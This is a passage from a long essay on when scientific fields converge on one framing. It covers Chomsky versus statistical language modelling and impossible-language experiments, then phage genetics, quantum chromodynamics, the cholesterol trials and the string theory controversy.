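Chomsky's teacher, Zellig Harris, wanted to combine grammar with the statistics of how words occur together. According to Pereira, the rise of generative linguistics in the early 1960s drew attention away from such work. Critics attribute much of that rise to money and tactics. Koerner (1994), in *The Anatomy of a Revolution in the Social Sciences*, notes that membership of the Linguistic Society of America (LSA) grew from 829 in 1950 to 4,383 in 1970, as federal money poured into universities. Chomsky said in 1971 that MIT paid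 only 30 or 40% of his salary and most of the rest came from the Defense Department.

The linguist James McCawley, a former doctoral student of Chomsky's, described how this growth favoured one school. Universities were starting new linguistics programmes, and administrators hired generative grammarians to run them because the most visible new work was in generative grammar. Existing departments had to teach the theory to attract students, who then added to the school's numbers. McCawley thought that public money, however fairly administered, could let a group expand without showing that its ideas deserved it.

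Frederick Newmeyer, a generative syntactician and former LSA secretary-treasurer, disputes the charge of a generativist takeover. *Has the LSA Been a Generativist-Dominated Organisation?* (Newmeyer 2020) sorts the society's 52 presidents since 1968 by orientation. Nineteen were generative grammarians of some kind, but only three of those were MIT-style syntacticians. A sociolinguist edited the society's journal, *Language*, from 1966 to 1987. By Newmeyer's classification, five of the 24 full articles in the journal's 2018 volume were at least partly MIT-style syntax. If we treat his ten categories of president as separate framings, the effective number of framings (1/H) is 7.4. It falls to 4.6 if we merge the three generative categories.

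These figures rule out a monopoly over the LSA, but they are a poor measure of what the critics complained about. The presidency is largely honorary, and most of Newmeyer's categories are subfields. A phonetician is not a rival to a generative syntactician, because they study different things. Society offices also don't show who got jobs and grants in the 1960s.

Here too, the result depends on the denominator, because generative grammar had a modest share of linguistics but a very large share of the work on its own central question. At the LSA's January 2019 meeting, MIT-style syntax filled nine of the 36 regular sessions. The meeting had no sessions devoted to other kinds of syntax or to the functional and cognitive schools that reject generative assumptions, though papers from those schools appeared in other sessions. Koerner's evidence is consistent with this, since it includes several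 rival schools that survived the 1960s and later thrived.

Many linguists misjudged the balance between generative and other work in their field. Chomsky said in 1982 that he had always been almost completely isolated in linguistics. Sarah Thomason, who edited *Language* from 1988 to 1994, recalled that in the same week one rejected author wrote to accuse her of bias against anything generative and another wrote to complain that she published only generative articles.

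### The statistical approach survives in engineering

In the 1960s, machine translation relied mostly on handwritten dictionaries and rules rather than statistics. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which American government agencies had set up to assess the work, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee recommended support for basic research in computational linguistics, but American funding for machine translation collapsed.

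In 1969, the committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, comparing its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He doubted that a machine could transcribe general speech without something like a native speaker's knowledge of the language, and Bell Laboratories stopped its work on the problem for several years.

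Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which started in 1972, showed that a machine could get a long way without such knowledge. The group treated recognition as a problem of decoding. Given a sound signal A, the system looks for the sequence of words W that maximises

P(W) × P(A | W)

P(A | W) measures how well the sounds fit the words. P(W) is the probability of the words, which Chomsky had dismissed as irrelevant to grammar, and it comes from a statistical language model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better than "recognise speech", at 0.003 against 0.002. If the language model makes "recognise speech" a thousand times as probable, that difference outweighs the fit to the sounds, and the system scores "recognise speech" about 670 times higher.

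IBM paid for this research, so it didn't need the approval of any linguistics department. The group judged its work by counting wrong words, which required no agreement on what a speaker knows. By the mid-1980s it had a dictation system with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. It then applied the same method to translation, using the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament to train a system that turned French into English. DARPA also began funding language projects that competed on shared test data. In the 1990s statistical methods spread through most of computational linguistics.

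More support from linguists probably would not have brought useful systems much sooner. Pereira calls the exponential growth in computer speed and storage the proximate cause of the successes, because the models had to count events in very large bodies of text. The theoretical mistake is harder to excuse, because Good's smoothing method was available from the start, and a field with more statisticians might have corrected the 1957 argument within a few years.

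### Do language models refute Chomsky?

The two camps had little reason to argue while they worked on different problems, but that changed as the engineers' systems improved. At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky said that statistical work on language had succeeded only in approximating unanalysed data, and he considered this a novel idea of scientific success. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in an essay that the world's search engines, speech recognisers and translation systems relied on trained statistical models. He thought these results were evidence about language, and that accurate description had always been part of science.

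*Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) goes further. It argues that language models are genuine theories of language, and that their success undermines strong claims that language is innate. The earlier version, first circulated in 2023, said it undermines "virtually every strong claim" of innateness.

Kodner and colleagues replied with four objections:

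- Language models need several orders of magnitude more data than people do. GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on 300 billion words or parts of words. At ten million words a year, a five-year-old has heard at most 50 million, or one six-thousandth as many.
- An artificial system may reveal little about a natural one, much as aeroplanes tell us little about how birds fly.
- A scientific theory has to provide explanations that people can interpret, and accurate predictions are not enough.
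- To judge whether a model matches human ability, researchers first need a theory of what that ability is, and generative linguistics supplies one.

The strongest objection is about data. A system that learns grammar from 300 billion words does not show that a child could learn it from 50 million without inborn help. But Kodner and colleagues also say that any bias that let a model learn from small data would be "some form of" universal grammar. This makes universal grammar almost impossible to refute, because every learner has biases. Pereira's distinction applies here because the disputed claim is that the biases are specific to language.

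In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Futrell and Mahowald reject both the view that language models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that they have made linguistic theory worthless. The article drew 25 commentaries. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they object to the "String Statistics Strawman", their name for the inference that models can represent only strings of words because they learn from strings of words. Children learn from a stream of sound, and no one concludes that they can represent only sound. Tests that alter a model's internal states show that models do represent phrases within phrases.

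Futrell and Mahowald agree that language models might turn out to use the structures that generative linguists describe, and would count that as a striking victory for generative theory. They add that the models' success does not by itself support the theory, because the models came from a different tradition. A connectionist from the 1980s could fairly cite them as evidence that the connectionist approach could work.

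### Experiments on impossible languages

One part of the dispute can be tested by experiment. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, the models lack whatever limits human languages to the forms they take.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by altering English text in several ways and training small models from scratch on each version. They trained five models per version, using GPT-2 small, a 2019 design with about 100 million parameters. In some versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule for each sentence length. In others, they reversed all or part of the sentence. In a third group, they put the marker for singular or plural verbs four words after the verb, as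 in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S" instead of "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

The main measure was perplexity, the model's average uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Every impossible language had a higher perplexity than its English control. The randomly shuffled languages were the hardest to learn. The reversed languages were much closer to English, and the differences for the displaced marker were "quite minimal". A more sensitive test, which measured how much probability the models assigned to the marker in its proper place, also favoured the natural version. Kallini and colleagues suspect that the models learn languages more easily when related words are close together.

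Critics attacked both the design and the interpretation. Hunter showed that the marker experiment changes two things at once. In the control, the marker sits next to the verb, while in the impossible language it is both distant from the verb and placed by counting. A fair test would compare two distant markers, one placed by counting and the other by phrase structure, as in "He clean it with a big S red broom" and "He clean it S with a big red broom". Generative theory predicts that people find only the second kind natural.

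In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that the hardest languages were random or more complex, so any learner would struggle with them. They give more weight to the finding that models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the 2024 experiments, reply that every altered language was harder. Both statements are true because some of the differences were small.

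The results are also less consistent beyond English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained models on matched texts in 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language was easier for the models than all its altered versions. In the twelfth, Italian, swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference. But the models did not separate real languages from impossible ones overall, because ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for them than a shuffled version of English.

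Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, ran 54 comparisons across nine languages and found the real language easier to learn in only 28, no better than chance (p = 0.892). Their count gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and most of the learning curves nearly coincided. They also used different training settings, which they acknowledge could have changed the results. Still, a preference that disappears when the settings change is weak evidence of a human-like bias. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, draw a similar conclusion from the inconsistencies.

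*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much lower final loss (a measure of prediction error) for natural language than for reversed text, 0.83 against 1.81. The result rests on one training run per language and conflicts with the 2024 experiments, which found only a small gap between the two.

All these studies used GPT-2, so *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each impossible language than on its English control.

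| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle by sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered words first, then odd | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that scale lets models master impossible languages, as Chomsky had claimed. The table only partly supports this, because most of the drop comes between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, and a further 28-fold increase in size changes much less. The Qwen models had also learned ordinary language from enormous amounts of text before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered English. A model that knows English and has to undo a reversal has an easier task than a child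 who hears only reversed sentences.

The evidence from humans is not clear-cut either. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. Hunter answers that people may solve such puzzles with mental abilities other than those they use for language. If so, the useful evidence is what a learner finds easier, but nobody has yet run the fair comparison between counting and phrase structure that Hunter proposed.

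### Two questions that the dispute runs together

The statistical approach won the contest to build working systems. No hand-written grammar ever came close to what language models now do. Feedback in this contest was quick and public, because anyone could count the mistakes a speech recogniser made in transcribing a sentence.

Which approach explains human language is still an open question. Generative linguists got frequent feedback by asking speakers whether a sentence sounded right. This feedback showed them when a particular rule was wrong, but they could repair the rule and keep the framing, so it didn't show whether the framing was wrong. The same problem affects how people judge language models. Gary Lupyan argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that rating the models by how well they fit one theory of language is "self-serving and unscientific" and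 could isolate linguists from the other language sciences. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, blames the field's present crisis more on its limited social ambitions than on any lack of rigour.

The best evidence on whether children need inborn grammar would come from models that learn from as little language as children hear, but Kodner and colleagues complain that the large, well-funded engineering teams put far more effort into learning from enormous data. The gap between the amount of language models train on and the amount people need has grown since they wrote. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) puts the training data of a modern model at tens of trillions of words or word parts, about a million times what a person needs. It also describes a model that trained only on artificial sequences, with no human language,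 and could then learn to predict natural text from examples in its input. The case for inborn constraints specific to language becomes weaker if general experience with structured sequences can replace much of the missing data, but it remains strong if models still need far more language than a child does.

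## Consolidations that paid off: phage genetics, the Standard Model and cholesterol

Some fields converged on one framing and were right to do so. Geneticists did this with bacterial viruses in the 1940s, particle physicists with gauge theory after 1973, and heart researchers with cholesterol over most of the twentieth century. The virus researchers could often test an idea within a day or two, while the cholesterol researchers waited decades for a decisive trial.

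### The phage treaty of 1944

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had turned to biology, began studying them at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in the late 1930s because they seemed the simplest system for investigating how living things reproduce. One phage enters a bacterium, and about half an hour later the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages. On a plate covered with bacteria, each phage that multiplies leaves a clear spot, so researchers can count phages by eye.

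As Hayes (1993) recounts in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, most phage researchers before 1944 used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If one laboratory found that its phage burst a cell in 20 minutes and another found 35, nobody could tell whether someone had made a mistake or the two viruses differed. Delbrück therefore negotiated a "phage treaty", under which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Laboratories could then learn from disagreements between their results and build on each other's numbers.

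Delbrück also trained people to work in the same way. In 1945 he started an annual phage course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The course had an admission test in mathematics and taught more than 400 students over 26 years. At least 30 of the roughly 130 students who took the first ten courses became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists.

The treaty concentrated work within phage research, a very small part of biology. The first phage meeting, in 1947, drew eight people, and by the late 1950s only about 100 people did basic research on phages. Most geneticists were still studying fruit flies, maize and other organisms, so a wrong choice by Delbrück would have done little harm to biology as a whole.

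The group most wanted to know what a phage passes on to its offspring. A phage is about half protein and half DNA, and in the 1940s most biologists favoured protein as the genetic material because DNA seemed too repetitive to carry complex information. Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase tested both candidates in phage T2. They labelled the protein of some phages with radioactive sulfur, which DNA lacks, and the DNA of others with radioactive phosphorus, which is almost absent from phage protein. They let the phages attach to bacteria, then ran the mixture in a blender to shear off whatever was still on the outside of the cells.

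In *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, Hershey and Chase (1952) reported that the blender removed 75% of the sulfur but only 15% of the phosphorus, and that the bacteria went on to produce new phages. A quarter of the sulfur stayed with the cells, so this result alone didn't rule out a role for protein. The offspring were stronger evidence against one, because they contained under 1% of the parents' radioactive sulfur but at least 30% of their phosphorus. Hershey and Chase still concluded only that the protein probably had no function in the growth of phages inside the cell and that the DNA had "some function".

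James Watson, who had trained in the phage group, and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA the following year. According to *T4 bacteriophage as a phage display platform*, experiments with the phage T4 and related strains later provided the first evidence that the genetic code is read three bases at a time. They also led to the discovery of messenger RNA, which carries instructions from genes to the cell's protein-making machinery.

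The group's shared outlook also had drawbacks. In 1944 Oswald Avery's laboratory in New York published good biochemical evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits between bacteria. Delbrück had known of the work since 1943, but the phage group made little of it until Hershey and Chase reached the same conclusion in 1952, in an experiment that Hayes considers less rigorous. Salvador Luria, Delbrück's closest collaborator, later said that they had both been "reacting negatively to biochemistry".

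The choice of viruses also hid lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant in a bacterium and passes to the bacterium's descendants. The T phages generally kill the cells they infect instead. Bertani (2004), in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century*, says that no one could have learned about lysogeny from the T phages, and that restricting materials too far will "defer some discoveries". The French microbiologist André Lwoff recalled that the American school "condemned lysogeny" in 1949 and that it became a heresy.

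Lwoff studied it anyway, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, using a different bacterium. *Interaction among Virus, Cell, and Organism* (Lwoff, 1965) describes how he followed a single cell through 19 divisions without seeing it release any phages, although its descendants could still produce them. After a year of discouraging work, he and two colleagues found that ultraviolet light made nearly all the bacteria burst and release phages. Later research showed that the dormant virus sits in the bacterium's chromosome, where a repressor molecule keeps it inactive, and this became an important example of how cells switch genes off. The Paris and Caltech groups also exchanged researchers, so the Americans soon learned about dormant viruses, which they could not observe in their own phages.

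Delbrück had hoped that studying reproduction would reveal new laws of physics, but it revealed none. This did little damage to the field, because the treaty only committed researchers to using certain viruses, and they could still disagree about how to explain reproduction.

### How gauge theory displaced the bootstrap

Particle physics replaced one dominant framing with another. In the early 1960s physicists could not explain the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Quantum field theory, which treats particles as disturbances in fields, had worked very well for electromagnetism. Physicists usually calculate with it by adding up a series of corrections. If the strength of a force is 0.01, the corrections might be about 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001, and the later ones hardly matter. The strong force was too strong for this method, because at a strength of 10, for example, the corrections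 grow to 10, 100 and 1,000, and the sum is useless.

Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley proposed to do without fields and work instead with the S-matrix, a table that gives the likelihood of every outcome of every possible collision. The S-matrix has to obey general principles, for example that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. *From Hadrons to Gravitons via Strings* (2024) describes the boldest part of the programme, the "bootstrap", which held that hadrons, the particles that feel the strong force, exist because of forces produced by the exchange of hadrons. On this view no hadron was elementary, and supporters hoped that only one S-matrix would satisfy all the principles.

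David Gross, who was Chew's doctoral student, writes in *Twenty Five Years of Asymptotic Freedom* (1998) that a generation of young theorists at Berkeley grew up "ignorant of field theory", and that Lev Landau's influence kept young physicists in the Soviet Union from working on it at all. Gross doesn't say how many physicists this affected. He was also on the winning side, and warns that "history is written by the victorious".

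The framing also influenced which experiments people valued. Most laboratories measured glancing collisions, the kind S-matrix theory covered most fully, and many physicists ridiculed plans to study violent ones. In 1964 two Soviet physicists, Vanyashin and Terentev, calculated that a certain kind of charge behaves in the opposite way to electric charge, but they dismissed the result as absurd, even though its sign was correct.

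In the late 1960s, experimenters at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center fired electrons at protons. In the most violent collisions, the electrons scattered as if the proton contained tiny objects that barely affected one another at short distances. These objects looked like quarks, which theorists had proposed in 1964 but mostly regarded as a mathematical device. Yet no collision had ever knocked a quark loose, which suggested that very strong forces held quarks together.

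Gross set out to prove that no field theory could explain this. He planned to show first that only a theory whose force weakens at short distances would fit the data, and then that no such theory exists. By the spring of 1973 he and his colleagues had ruled out every candidate except non-Abelian gauge theories. In a gauge theory, forces follow from a symmetry that must hold separately at every point in space and time. In the non-Abelian kind, the particles that carry the force also carry its charge.

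For the theory that physicists now use for the strong force, the answer depends on the sign of

b = 11/2 − n/3

where n is the number of types of quark. Quarks partly screen a charge, as electrons do in electromagnetism, and contribute the n/3. Gluons, the particles that carry the force, reinforce the charge as the distance grows, and contribute the 11/2. If b is positive, the force weakens at short distances. With the six types of quark known today, b is 3.5, and it would take 17 types to make it negative. Gross and his student Frank Wilczek briefly got the answer they expected because of a sign error, which Gross caught while writing up the work. David Politzer at Harvard obtained the same result independently.

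The new theory, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), soon faced a difficult test. When electrons collide with their antiparticles, they can produce hadrons or a pair of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. QCD predicts that at high energies the ratio of the two outcomes approaches three times the sum of the squared quark charges. The three quarks then known had charges of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, so the ratio should have been 3 × (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 2. In the spring of 1974 the experimenter Burton Richter reported that the measured ratio had passed 2 and was still rising with energy.

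Some theorists suspected a fourth quark, called charm, because the gauge theory of the weak force (which causes some kinds of radioactive decay) already needed one. Its charge of 2/3 would raise the predicted ratio to 3.3. That November two teams announced a particle made of a charm quark and its antiquark. Gross says the discovery convinced many of the remaining sceptics.

Other confirmation took longer. QCD predicted small deviations from the simple scattering pattern, but a senior colleague told Gross that nobody would see them in their lifetime. The first evidence came between 1975 and 1978, and by 1998 some measurements agreed with the theory to better than 1%. The gauge theories of the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces together make up the Standard Model. In 1983 experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W and Z particles, which carry the weak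 force, close to the predicted masses. CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012, 48 years after theorists first proposed it. The Higgs search was a looser test because the theory had not fixed the particle's mass, but a thorough search that found nothing would have forced physicists to revise the theory.

S-matrix theory lost most of its following, but string theory grew out of it. Schwarz (2012), in *The Early History of String Theory and Supersymmetry*, calls string theory the "ultimate realization" of S-matrix theory. *String Theory: The Early Years* notes that physicists still use S-matrix ideas for collisions that cannot be calculated as a series of corrections.

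Bootstrap theorists were wrong to hope for a unique answer because, as Gross points out, infinitely many S-matrices satisfy their principles. But the tools of the abandoned programme were useful, and the method came back this century with a more modest aim. *Physics of the Analytic S-Matrix* (2023) explains that researchers now use consistency conditions to explore the range of possible theories, after a similar approach had great success with conformal field theories, which describe systems that look the same at every scale.

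### Cholesterol and the 1994 trial

The cholesterol hypothesis is that high blood cholesterol causes atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in artery walls that leads to heart attacks. According to *Akira Endo: Father of Statins*, Adolf Windaus reported in 1910 that diseased aortas contained 25 times as much cholesterol as healthy ones, and in 1913 Nikolai Anitschkow linked a high-cholesterol diet to arterial disease in rabbits. A 1939 study found that people with inherited high cholesterol had far more heart disease than others. The Framingham Study, which followed residents of a Massachusetts town, linked cholesterol to coronary risk in its first report in 1957.

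None of this proved that lowering cholesterol would save anyone. *Pushing the limits of LDL cholesterol* reports that substantial opposition remained half a century after the rabbit experiments. The lipid researcher Daniel Steinberg, in *An Interpretive History of the Cholesterol Controversy* (2004 to 2006), attributes some of this opposition to experiments on rats and dogs, whose blood cholesterol hardly rises on a diet that makes rabbits ill. Steinberg took part in the controversy himself, and chaired the 1984 government conference that endorsed lowering cholesterol.

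Critics called the hypothesis dogma for decades. They had a better case against the claim that eating less saturated fat prevents heart disease than against the claim that blood cholesterol causes it. Saturated fat does raise blood cholesterol, but *Saturated fatty acids and cardiovascular risk* says that diet trials measuring illness, taken together, contradicted the dietary claim. American authorities still issued dietary advice in 1977. That year the physician George Mann wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a generation of research on diet and the heart had ended in disarray.

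Drugs let researchers test the claim about blood cholesterol more directly, and the early results were mixed. In a World Health Organization trial reported in 1978, clofibrate lowered cholesterol and prevented some heart attacks, but more of the men who took it died. In an American trial of 3,806 men with high cholesterol, reported in 1984, 7.0% of those given cholestyramine had a heart attack or died of coronary disease over seven years, compared with 8.6% of those given a placebo. Total deaths were nearly the same, with 68 on the drug and 71 on placebo. A sceptic could reasonably say that nobody had yet shown that lowering cholesterol made people live longer.

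Statins, which the Japanese biochemist Akira Endo discovered in the 1970s, lower cholesterol much more. The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, published in 1994, recruited 4,444 people with high cholesterol who had already had angina or a heart attack. It assigned them at random to simvastatin or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which, and followed them for a median of 5.4 years. Its main outcome was death from any cause, so any deaths the drug caused would offset those it prevented.

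| Outcome | Placebo (2,223 people) | Simvastatin (2,221 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary deaths | 189 (8.5%) | 111 (5.0%) |
| Other deaths | 67 (3.0%) | 71 (3.2%) |
| All deaths | 256 (11.5%) | 182 (8.2%) |

The drug lowered LDL cholesterol, the kind most closely tied to heart disease, by 35% and the risk of death by 30%. Dissenters often complain that the 30% sounds more impressive than the absolute difference, which was 3.3 percentage points. That difference still means that treating about 30 such patients for five years prevented one death, and there was no sign of the extra deaths that had spoiled the clofibrate result.

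The trial did not prove that lower cholesterol was the reason. Statins block an early step in how the body makes cholesterol, and the body also needs that step to make other molecules. *The “Mevalonate hypothesis”* therefore proposes an explanation of atherosclerosis that does not depend on cholesterol. This objection was reasonable in 1994 but is weaker now. Evolocumab lowers LDL cholesterol by a different route, and in a 2017 trial of 27,564 patients it reduced major cardiovascular events from 11.3% to 9.8%, although it did not reduce deaths.

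Other critics emphasise inflammation. They are at least partly right, but inflammation and cholesterol can both contribute to the same disease. Another 2017 trial found that canakinumab, an anti-inflammatory drug, reduced heart attacks without lowering LDL cholesterol. Panchal and Brown (2019), in *Cholesterol versus Inflammation as Cause of Chronic Diseases*, accept the case for controlling inflammation but also point to the evidence for the cholesterol hypothesis that had built up by the time of Steinberg's history.

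*Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) describes how the sugar industry paid Harvard researchers in the 1960s for reviews that blamed fat and cholesterol and played down sugar. It adds that some historians think the industry merely exploited an existing bias. The payments are a good reason to distrust the period's dietary advice, but they have little bearing on a randomised drug trial thirty years later.

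It is hard to say how much of heart research the cholesterol camp controlled. Official policy supported it by the 1980s, before it had shown that treatment prolonged life. But its opponents were not shut out, since Mann could publish in one of medicine's leading journals and work on inflammation continued.

### What the successes share, and what hindsight hides

In all three fields, researchers obtained results that could have gone against the leading view and that its opponents had reason to accept. Gross was trying to disprove field theory when he found the evidence for it. The Scandinavian trial measured total deaths, the outcome sceptics of cholesterol treatment had asked about. Speed was less important, since that trial came 81 years after Anitschkow's rabbit experiments. But the delay meant that governments had to give advice before they knew whether it was sound.

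People who disagreed with the dominant framing also had somewhere to work. Lwoff had a laboratory in Paris, and field theory survived the bootstrap years partly because it still worked for electromagnetism. So when new evidence arrived, some researchers knew enough to use it. By contrast, few people who could have used backpropagation were still working on neural networks when Werbos described it in 1974.

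These features may not be what made the consolidations succeed. This section includes only cases that turned out well, and fields that failed may have had the same features. Judgments of success also change over time. A physicist listing successful consolidations in 1965 might well have included the bootstrap, and a doctor listing harmful dogmas in 1978, just after the clofibrate trial, could have included the cholesterol hypothesis. Much of the history also comes from people on the winning side, including Gross, Lwoff and Steinberg.

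Success also doesn't prove that a field was concentrated to the right degree. The phage group might have taken DNA seriously in 1944 if it had included more biochemists. If more theorists had still respected field theory in 1964, someone might have understood Vanyashin and Terentev's "absurd" sign nine years before Gross, Wilczek and Politzer did.

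## String theory's rise, its share of jobs and the case against it, 1984 to 2017

String theory grew out of the S-matrix programme of the 1960s, and after 1984 it became the leading attempt to combine gravity with quantum theory. By 2006 it still had no experimental test, and two books that year accused its supporters of dominating theoretical physics on the basis of what the theory might achieve.

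### Why gravity seemed to need strings

The Standard Model covers every known force except gravity. Einstein's general relativity describes gravity as the curving of space and time by mass, but the usual quantum methods fail when physicists apply them to general relativity. In quantum field theory, the corrections to a calculation often come out infinite. For electromagnetism, physicists can absorb the infinities into a few measured numbers, such as the mass and charge of the electron, and then predict everything else. But the effective strength of gravity grows with the square of the energy, so each round of corrections brings new kinds of infinity, and each kind requires another measured number. Physicists would need infinitely many measurements to predict what happens at very high energies.

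These infinities arise because point particles can come arbitrarily close together. String theory replaces the points with tiny vibrating strings, which join and split over a small region instead of at a single point. This seems to remove the infinities. Each way of vibrating looks like a different particle from a distance. One has the properties of the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity, so a theory of strings necessarily includes gravity.

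The price is extra dimensions. Let D be the number of dimensions, counting time. A massless particle like the photon can vibrate in D − 2 independent directions, which is two in everyday space, while a particle with mass has D − 1. A string can vibrate only sideways, which also gives it D − 2 directions, so its simplest photon-like vibration fits relativity only if its mass is exactly zero. For superstrings, the version of the theory that includes matter particles, quantum theory gives the mass m of that vibration as

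m² ∝ 1/2 − (D − 2)/16

The 1/2 is the energy of the vibration. The other term comes from the slight trembling that quantum theory requires even of a string at rest, which contributes −1/16 for each sideways direction. The two terms cancel only if D − 2 = 8, so D must be 10. *Resource Letter NSST-1* points out that this assumes the dimensions have certain familiar properties. Since people notice only four dimensions, string theorists suppose that the other six are curled up too small to see.

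Few physicists took this seriously before 1984, mainly because they expected the theory to contain anomalies. An anomaly occurs when a symmetry of the original equations fails once quantum effects are included. If the forces depend on that symmetry, the theory gives nonsensical results, such as probabilities that do not add up to one. Theories that treat left and right differently, as the weak force does, are especially prone to anomalies.

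In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that in ten dimensions the anomalies can cancel. One condition is that the theory must have exactly 496 force-carrying particles of the photon's general type. The symmetries SO(32), with 32 × 31/2 = 496, and E8×E8, with 248 + 248 = 496, both work, and almost no others do. This attracted theorists because a demand for consistency had nearly fixed the theory without help from experiment. Lindley, in *Strung Out*, adds that the surviving theories had enough room for all the known particles. According to *The String Theory Backlash* (2006), most people who were paying attention had expected string theory to fail, and *Physics Today* reported the result under the headline "Anomaly Cancellation Launches Superstring Bandwagon."

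### The landscape problem

Some theorists hoped that mathematics alone would single out one theory of everything, but by the end of the 1980s they had five consistent superstring theories. In 1995 they found evidence that all five were limits of a single deeper theory in eleven dimensions, called M-theory. Duff (2011), in *String and M-theory*, counts this as major progress, along with the first microscopic derivation of the 1970s formula for black hole entropy.

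The number of solutions was a much worse problem. Six dimensions can curl up in many shapes, and fields resembling magnetic fields can thread the holes in each shape. If a shape has 500 places for such a field and each field can take ten values, there are 10^500 combinations. Each combination gives a universe with its own particles and forces. Physicists call this collection the landscape.

A rough calculation shows why the number of solutions matters. The Standard Model has about 25 adjustable numbers. Suppose physicists measured all of them to ten digits, and string theory had 10^500 solutions spread evenly over the possible values. Only one solution in 10^250 would fit the measurements, but that would still leave 10^250 solutions, which could give different predictions for everything not yet measured. The even spread is only an assumption for this example, since nobody knows how the solutions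 are distributed.

Some string theorists treat the landscape as an explanation. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg argued that if many universes exist, people should find themselves in one where the energy of empty space, now called dark energy, is small enough for life but not zero. Astronomers discovered a small positive dark energy in 1998. The string theorist Joe Polchinski, in *Guest Blogger*, a 2006 review of the two critical books, suggests that string theory may already have a connection to observation. But Weinberg's argument works for any large number of universes, with or without strings. Smolin, in *A Crisis in Fundamental Physics*, objects that if the only firm prediction is that our universe permits life, no experiment could confirm or refute the theory.

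Duff replies that the problem would remain even if everyone abandoned string theory, because any final theory has to explain why there are four forces and three families of matter particles, and no rival can. His point about the rivals is fair, but string theory had attracted people partly because it seemed likely to answer such questions, and by 2006 that hope had faded.

### Smolin's case and Woit's case

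Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics* and Peter Woit's *Not Even Wrong* both came out in 2006. Smolin, of the Perimeter Institute in Canada, had worked on string theory and on a rival, loop quantum gravity, which applies quantum theory directly to the geometry of space and time. He complained that string theory describes strings moving through a fixed space, whereas in general relativity space responds to matter. Polchinski answered that this was a feature of the mathematical language, not of the physics. He added that Juan Maldacena had partly solved the problem in 1997 by showing that some string theories appear to be equivalent to an ordinary quantum theory on the boundary of their space. *Lee Smolin's response* (2007) calls that a very limited solution, because it fixes the geometry at the boundary and does not cover a universe like ours, with positive dark energy.

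Smolin thought the deeper problem was a style of research. Physicists had built the Standard Model through fast, competitive calculation, which worked while experiments kept producing unexpected results. Once those stopped, he argued, the tastes of a few prominent people determined what everyone worked on. He wanted more "seers", who think about foundations, alongside the "craftspeople" who excel at calculation.

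His remedies were therefore mostly institutional. In *Why No ‘New Einstein’?* (2005), he asked departments to keep rival programmes on their faculties, and asked funders to stop any programme from becoming dominant before it had convincing scientific proof. He also proposed ten-year fellowships for theorists under 40 whose work fits no existing approach. The book suggested capping any single programme at a third of a field's funding. This cap would keep the Herfindahl index at or below 1/3, so a field would always have at least three effective framings. *Smolin's Trouble with Physics* (2007) calls the idea naive, because researchers would get around it by redefining the categories. This is a serious weakness, since a funder would have to decide whether five variants of string theory were one programme or five.

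Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, made a narrower argument in *Polchinski Review at American Scientist and Cosmic Variance*. He accepts that string theory is interesting and sometimes useful, and says only that it failed as a unified theory of particles and gravity. He stresses that nobody knows exactly what the theory is, because its usual definition is an infinite series of corrections with no well-defined sum. Polchinski replied that quantum field theory was in the same position for half a century. Woit points out that the first approximations of the quantum theory of electromagnetism already agreed with experiment when physicists first wrote the theory down.

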